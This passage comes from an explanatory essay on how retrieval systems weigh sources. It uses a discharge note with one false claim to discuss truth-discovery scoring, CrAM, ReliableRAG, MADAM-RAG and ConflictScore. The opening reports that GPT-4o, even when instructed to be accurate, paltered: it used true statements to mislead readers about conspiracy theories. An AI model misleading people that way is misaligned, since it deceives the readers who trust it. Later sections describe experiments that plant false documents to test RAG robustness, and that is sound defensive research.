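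Even with the instruction, an automated fact-check rated 5.9% of GPT-4o's claims for the theories as false, down from 22.8% without it. With about twelve checkable claims per conversation, that is roughly two false claims in every three conversations. Some participants might therefore have believed one false claim among eleven accurate ones, as in the original discharge note. But belief also rose by 5.12 points in the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, so Costello and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't depend on widespread falsehood. They suggest that GPT-4o was *paltering*, or using true statements to mislead.

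In this experiment, a model instructed to be accurate still wrote misleading text, which another model might later retrieve as evidence. The readers were people, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to the same arguments.

### Two accurate authors

Knowing about the source helps here because it affects what a reader can infer from what the source leaves out. Suppose the three new statements in the discharge note leave a physician 50% sure that the patient had stopped taking her blood thinner, and that if she had still been taking it, a thorough doctor would have found and recorded evidence of this 80% of the time. Since the note contains no such evidence, Bayes' rule with these invented numbers implies that the physician should be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%, sure that she had stopped.

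Now suppose the hospital's lawyer wrote the same text to argue that she had stopped, and would have left out any evidence that she hadn't. The physician can then infer nothing from the absence of such evidence, and belief should stay at 50%. The same true sentences justify different conclusions depending on how their author chose them.

A record of accurate statements can't distinguish these authors, because neither writes anything false. Unlike a strategic source, the lawyer never needs to lie, even about things nobody can check. The physician would need to know whether each author usually includes facts that count against the conclusion. Comparing their earlier reports with fuller records could show this.

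But knowing an author's purpose does not show whether the conclusion is true. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, posts composed around true claims promoted their conclusions almost as strongly as those composed around rumours, with average scores of 0.89 and 0.90. The lawyer's purpose gives the physician a reason to look for the pharmacist's record before relying on the note, but the lawyer could still be right.

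## Weighting the document or weighting the claim in retrieval systems

Software that combines thousands of documents needs a rule for how much each one should count. Database researchers were working on such rules well before language models could read documents. Their methods, called *truth discovery*, jointly estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable when sources disagree. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), a source that often provides trustworthy information gets a high score, and a claim made by high-scoring sources is likely to be accepted. One reliable source can therefore outweigh several unreliable ones. In the survey's example, only one of three sources connects Barack Obama with Hawaii, but the method still chooses Hawaii.

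*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes TruthFinder, an early method that deliberately transfers credibility from some of a source's claims to others. It assumes that a source with mostly true claims about many things is probably right about other things too. TruthFinder scores each source by the average confidence in its claims, and each claim by the trustworthiness of the sources that make it.

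In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea at Google, using 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages. Search engines had traditionally judged pages by signals such as links, which mostly measure popularity, so gossip sites can score well without being reliable.

### How a false claim inherits a high score

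The basic model in *Knowledge-Based Trust* assumes that each question has one true answer and *n* false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A*, and each false answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Each source's answer then counts as a vote with a weight of

ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)).

This is the formula given earlier for four-option questions, with *n* in place of 3. A source that is 80% accurate has a vote of 1.4 on a yes-or-no question, where *n* is 1, and 3.7 on a question with ten possible false answers, because a mistaken source would be less likely to give that particular answer.

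The sources' accuracies aren't known in advance, so the program gives every source a starting value, such as 0.8, and calculates how probable each answer is. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. The program can compare sources because the web repeats many of the same facts, and without that overlap the method would be circular.

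In the original example below, other records confirm the note's nineteen true statements with near certainty, but only the note mentions whether the patient stopped taking her blood thinner. When only one source answers a question, the model gives that source's answer a probability of exactly *A*.

| Round | Note's accuracy | Weight of its vote | Probability that she stopped | Note's new accuracy |
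|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 0.9995 | 7.6 | 0.9995 | 0.99998 |

The program soon rates the false claim as practically certain, although it has no evidence about that claim. It assigns the claim the average probability of the other nineteen, which is almost 1. This estimate is too high because the program treats nineteen correct claims out of nineteen as proof that the source is perfect. The formula used earlier for the village forecasters would allow for the small sample and give 20/21, or about 95%.

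Even a contradicting record may not be enough to get the note's false claim rejected. Suppose the pharmacist's record gives the opposite answer, and its accuracy is fixed at 95%. Its vote has a weight of 2.9, so it beats the note in the first round. But the nineteen confirmed statements then raise the note's accuracy to about 96% and the weight of its vote to 3.1, so the note wins the second round, even though only the pharmacist phoned the daughter to check. This happens because the program gives the note a single accuracy for everything in it, so the facts that the doctor copied correctly add weight to the false claim.

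The program also has to decide what counts as a source. The extraction software found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages, which is not enough to judge a page by. *Knowledge-Based Trust* therefore merges such pages with others from the same website. Similarly, a short discharge note would be judged by the whole hospital's record, so accurate laboratory results would raise trust in what a doctor heard by phone.

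Misreadings also cause problems, as they do in claim decomposition. In one example, four web pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Five extraction programs read these pages and two others, and together they extract each answer twelve times. *Knowledge-Based Trust* estimates the reliability of the programs separately from that of the pages, so a page doesn't lose trust because a program misread it.

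### When the agreement is copied

Adding up votes also assumes that the sources are independent. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which copying violates this assumption. Five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only the first is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth copied from the third, with some changes, so a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

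The method detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on the truth but are unlikely to make the same error when many errors are possible. Ignoring the two copiers corrects two of the three wrong answers. Giving more weight to the first source, which now looks the most accurate, corrects the third.

A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the claim is yes-or-no, because two sources that are both wrong must give the same answer. If a rehabilitation clinic copied the statement about the blood thinner into its own file, the copy could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. Other shared errors might reveal the copying, but the discharge note has no other errors.

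### One weight for the whole document

Retrieval systems based on language models can also give each document a weight. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, label the credibility of each retrieved document as high, medium or low. They rate how relevant the document is to the question and lower that rating if the document is old. They also rate the reliability of its source, and use the lower of the two ratings as the label. A relevant, recent article from an unreliable website therefore gets a low label.

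Adding labels without training had mixed effects. In one test of 480 news quiz questions, where fake articles made up between half and three-quarters of the documents, labels raised Mistral 7B's score from 20.4% to 31.5% but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%. Pan and colleagues then trained models on about 15,000 labelled examples, and a version of Mistral 7B scored 61.3%. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that prompts can also make models give more weight to sources, but training had a much larger effect here.

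The training labels recorded how well each passage matched the question, so the models learned to rely on passages with high labels but not to identify reliable sources. In the news test, the researchers could give every fake article a low label because they already knew which ones were fake. A hospital's system would need another source for its labels.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's internal calculations instead. As a language model writes, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each part of its input. CrAM multiplies the attention on each document by that document's credibility score, then rescales the results so they add up to one. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, which it identifies by testing each head on 100 questions.

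With four accurate documents, Llama 3 8B answered 64.3% of trivia questions correctly. Adding one false document reduced this to 36.8%. CrAM raised accuracy to 64.4% with perfect credibility scores and to 62.2% with scores from GPT-3.5. Dropping the documents that GPT-3.5 scored poorly gave 57.7%. Deng and colleagues argue that dropping documents can lose useful information.

The false documents in this experiment each supported a wrong answer, so a single low score suited them, but no single score suits a discharge note with one false statement and nineteen true ones. A weight of 1 keeps all twenty statements, and a weight of 0 removes them all. Any weight in between reduces the influence of every statement by the same factor, so it doesn't make the model trust the statement about the blood thinner any less than the patient's age. A lower weight might help if another document contradicted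 the note, but otherwise the note would still contain the only answer to the physician's question.

CrAM also rescales credibility scores so that the least credible document gets 0 and the most credible gets 1. A note scored 9 out of 10 would therefore lose all its influence in the selected attention heads if the only other document scored 10. If the note were the only document, the formula would divide zero by zero.

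### A score for each claim

To keep the nineteen true statements and drop the false one, a system has to score them separately. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, published such a method in August. A language model first splits each document into *triples*, which are short facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Another model, the evaluator, scores each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. The system then ranks triples by

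*R* = αΦ + (1 − α)η,

where η is the credibility score and Φ measures how close the triple's meaning is to the question and any facts already chosen. Jiang and colleagues found that α = 0.4 gave the best balance.

The system combines the best triples into chains, because many questions need facts from more than one document. In one example, the question is which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use as its mascot after Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The first triple connects Harris's deal with Donald Duck, and the second gives 1934 as the year the character was created. The triples from a false document, in which the deal was about Mickey Mouse, rank too low to enter the chain.

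Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, HotPotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents, and the researchers added false documents written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B, with one false document per question in every row except the first.

| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
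|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Documents with low evaluator scores dropped | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG with evaluator scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG's ranking applied to whole documents, perfect scores | 47.9 | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| ReliableRAG with perfect scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

The most impressive results, those with perfect scores, are weak evidence for judging claims separately. "Perfect" means that every Wikipedia document scored 10 and every false document scored 1. Each triple apparently took its document's score, so the weighting was still by document. ReliableRAG's lead of 5.5 to 21.1 points over the same ranking applied to whole documents probably comes from breaking the text into short facts and connecting them. This would also explain why it did better with a false document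 than ordinary RAG did without one.

In a more realistic test using the evaluator's own scores, ReliableRAG beat the method that drops whole documents by 1.7 points on HotPotQA, 6.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.2 on MuSiQue. Some of this lead probably also comes from the chains.

Jiang and colleagues also increased the number of false documents from one to three, all supporting the same wrong answer. ReliableRAG's accuracy fell very little, and one version improved slightly on HotPotQA. This is unsurprising with perfect scores, since the extra documents rank as low as the first. Accuracy also held up with the evaluator's scores, while the accuracy of CrAM and the method of dropping documents fell substantially. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ReliableRAG finds and uses true statements in the false documents. Weighting by claim should make this possible, but they did not test the explanation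 separately.

### What the evaluator has to know

The method depends on the evaluator recognising false triples. The prompt includes an instruction to judge from "internal knowledge, reasoning, and inference" and an example of a false triple, which names Albert Einstein as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. A model can reject this triple because it has learned that Wilhelm Röntgen won the first prize.

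Judging triples was harder than judging documents. The evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, scored a Wikipedia document above a false one about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. For triples the figure was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 67% probably understates the evaluator's ability, because the test counted every triple from a false document as false, even if it was true. But triples also provide less evidence. A document's tone or an absurd detail elsewhere in it may reveal that it is false, and splitting the document into triples removes those clues.

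If the evaluator did equally well on the discharge note, about six of the nineteen true statements would, on average, score below the false one (0.33 × 19 = 6.3). A cut-off strict enough to remove the false statement would also remove those six, which is still much better than losing all nineteen.

The evaluator would probably do worse on the note, because its training text could not have included what this patient took. It might give all twenty statements similar scores, or it might score them all low because it is instructed to check whether the subject is an established entity and it has no information about her. If the scores were equal, the ranking would depend entirely on how well each statement matched the question. The statement about the blood thinner would then come first, because it answers the physician's question.

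A better evaluator helps with public facts but not with a patient's private history. Replacing GLM-4-Flash with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B raised HotPotQA accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3% in a version of the system without chains.

### Comparing one document with another

A system can detect that its documents disagree even if it doesn't have the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the same model. Each copy answers from its document, and an aggregator combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The copies then receive the aggregator's answer and can revise their own. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no copy changes its answer.

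The RAMDocs dataset contains 500 ambiguous questions, each with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and the rest are false or irrelevant. One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, while a false document gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

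MADAM-RAG raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on RAMDocs from 32.6% to 34.4%, compared with having the model read all the documents at once. Qwen2.5 72B improved more, from 20.6% to 26.4%. The gains were larger on FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is correct. Llama's accuracy there rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. All the methods got worse as Wang and colleagues added more false documents, though MADAM-RAG stayed ahead. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

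Giving each document its own copy of the model prevents a majority from outweighing a single correct document, such as the only one about the professor, but it also protects a single false document. The system can reject 1998 because another document gives a different birth year for the same man. But if only the discharge note mentions the blood thinner, one copy will answer that the patient stopped taking it, and the false answer is likely to survive because no other copy's answer contradicts it.

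Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether a response acknowledges disagreement among its sources. They split the response into claims and label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. If *D*⁺ documents support the claim and *D*⁻ contradict it, the level of conflict is

*D*⁻/(*D*⁺ + *D*⁻).

The score is an average over all the claims in the response, and lower is better. FActScore, by contrast, treats the documents as one body of evidence, so it can miss a document that contradicts a claim another document supports.

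Suppose a summary repeats the false statement about the blood thinner. If both the note and the pharmacist's record are available, the level of conflict for that claim is 1/2. Without the pharmacist's record, it is 0/1, or zero, which is the best possible score. A claim that no other document addresses therefore scores the same as one that other documents address without contradicting.

The method can also help a model correct its answers. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA using web search results, then showed it the conflicts and asked it to answer again. Its accuracy rose from 82.60% to 85.03%. When a model also first judged how trustworthy the documents were, accuracy reached 85.19%, a further gain of 0.16 points, or about one more correct answer out of roughly 800.

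Source trust may still be useful despite this small gain. The trustworthiness ratings may have been poor, and Liu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. They also added the ratings to a method that already showed the model where the documents disagreed, so the experiment didn't measure how much the ratings would help alone.

Better ratings might have mattered more in some cases. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative documents contained the claim that chewing it is also illegal. The number of documents supporting a claim is a poor guide to its accuracy when many of them repeat the same mistake.

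When only one document makes a claim, comparing documents can't show whether the claim is true, but it can show that the claim has a single source. The labels in *ConflictScore* already contain this information, since they mark one document as supporting the claim and all the others as irrelevant. A system could tell the physician that only the discharge note mentions the patient stopping her blood thinner. This warning would also appear beside many true statements, so it would be most useful for claims that could do serious harm if wrong. The system would also need to detect copying, or it would count the rehabilitation clinic's file as a second source and drop the warning.

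### What a citation to a whole document hides

A physician could notice some of this without a warning if the model's citations were precise enough. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on language models that cite evidence. The models cited whole documents in 43% of the papers and paragraphs in 40%, but single sentences in only 12% and individual tokens (words or parts of words) in 2%. These are shares of research papers, not of products in use. They searched for the papers in February 2025, when finer citations were already becoming more common.

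If a summary of the discharge note cites whole documents, the patient's age and the statement about her blood thinner both link to the same note. The physician can see that the information came from the hospital, which encourages source trust, but has to search the note for the sentence behind each claim. The link also doesn't show whether the summary changed the wording, for example by dropping a doubt recorded in the note.

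A citation to the exact sentence, preferably with a quotation, would make both problems easier to spot. The physician would see an unqualified claim about what happened at home, with no mention of who reported it, and could ask the daughter. The citation alone would not reveal that the statement is false, because the sentence in the note is false too.
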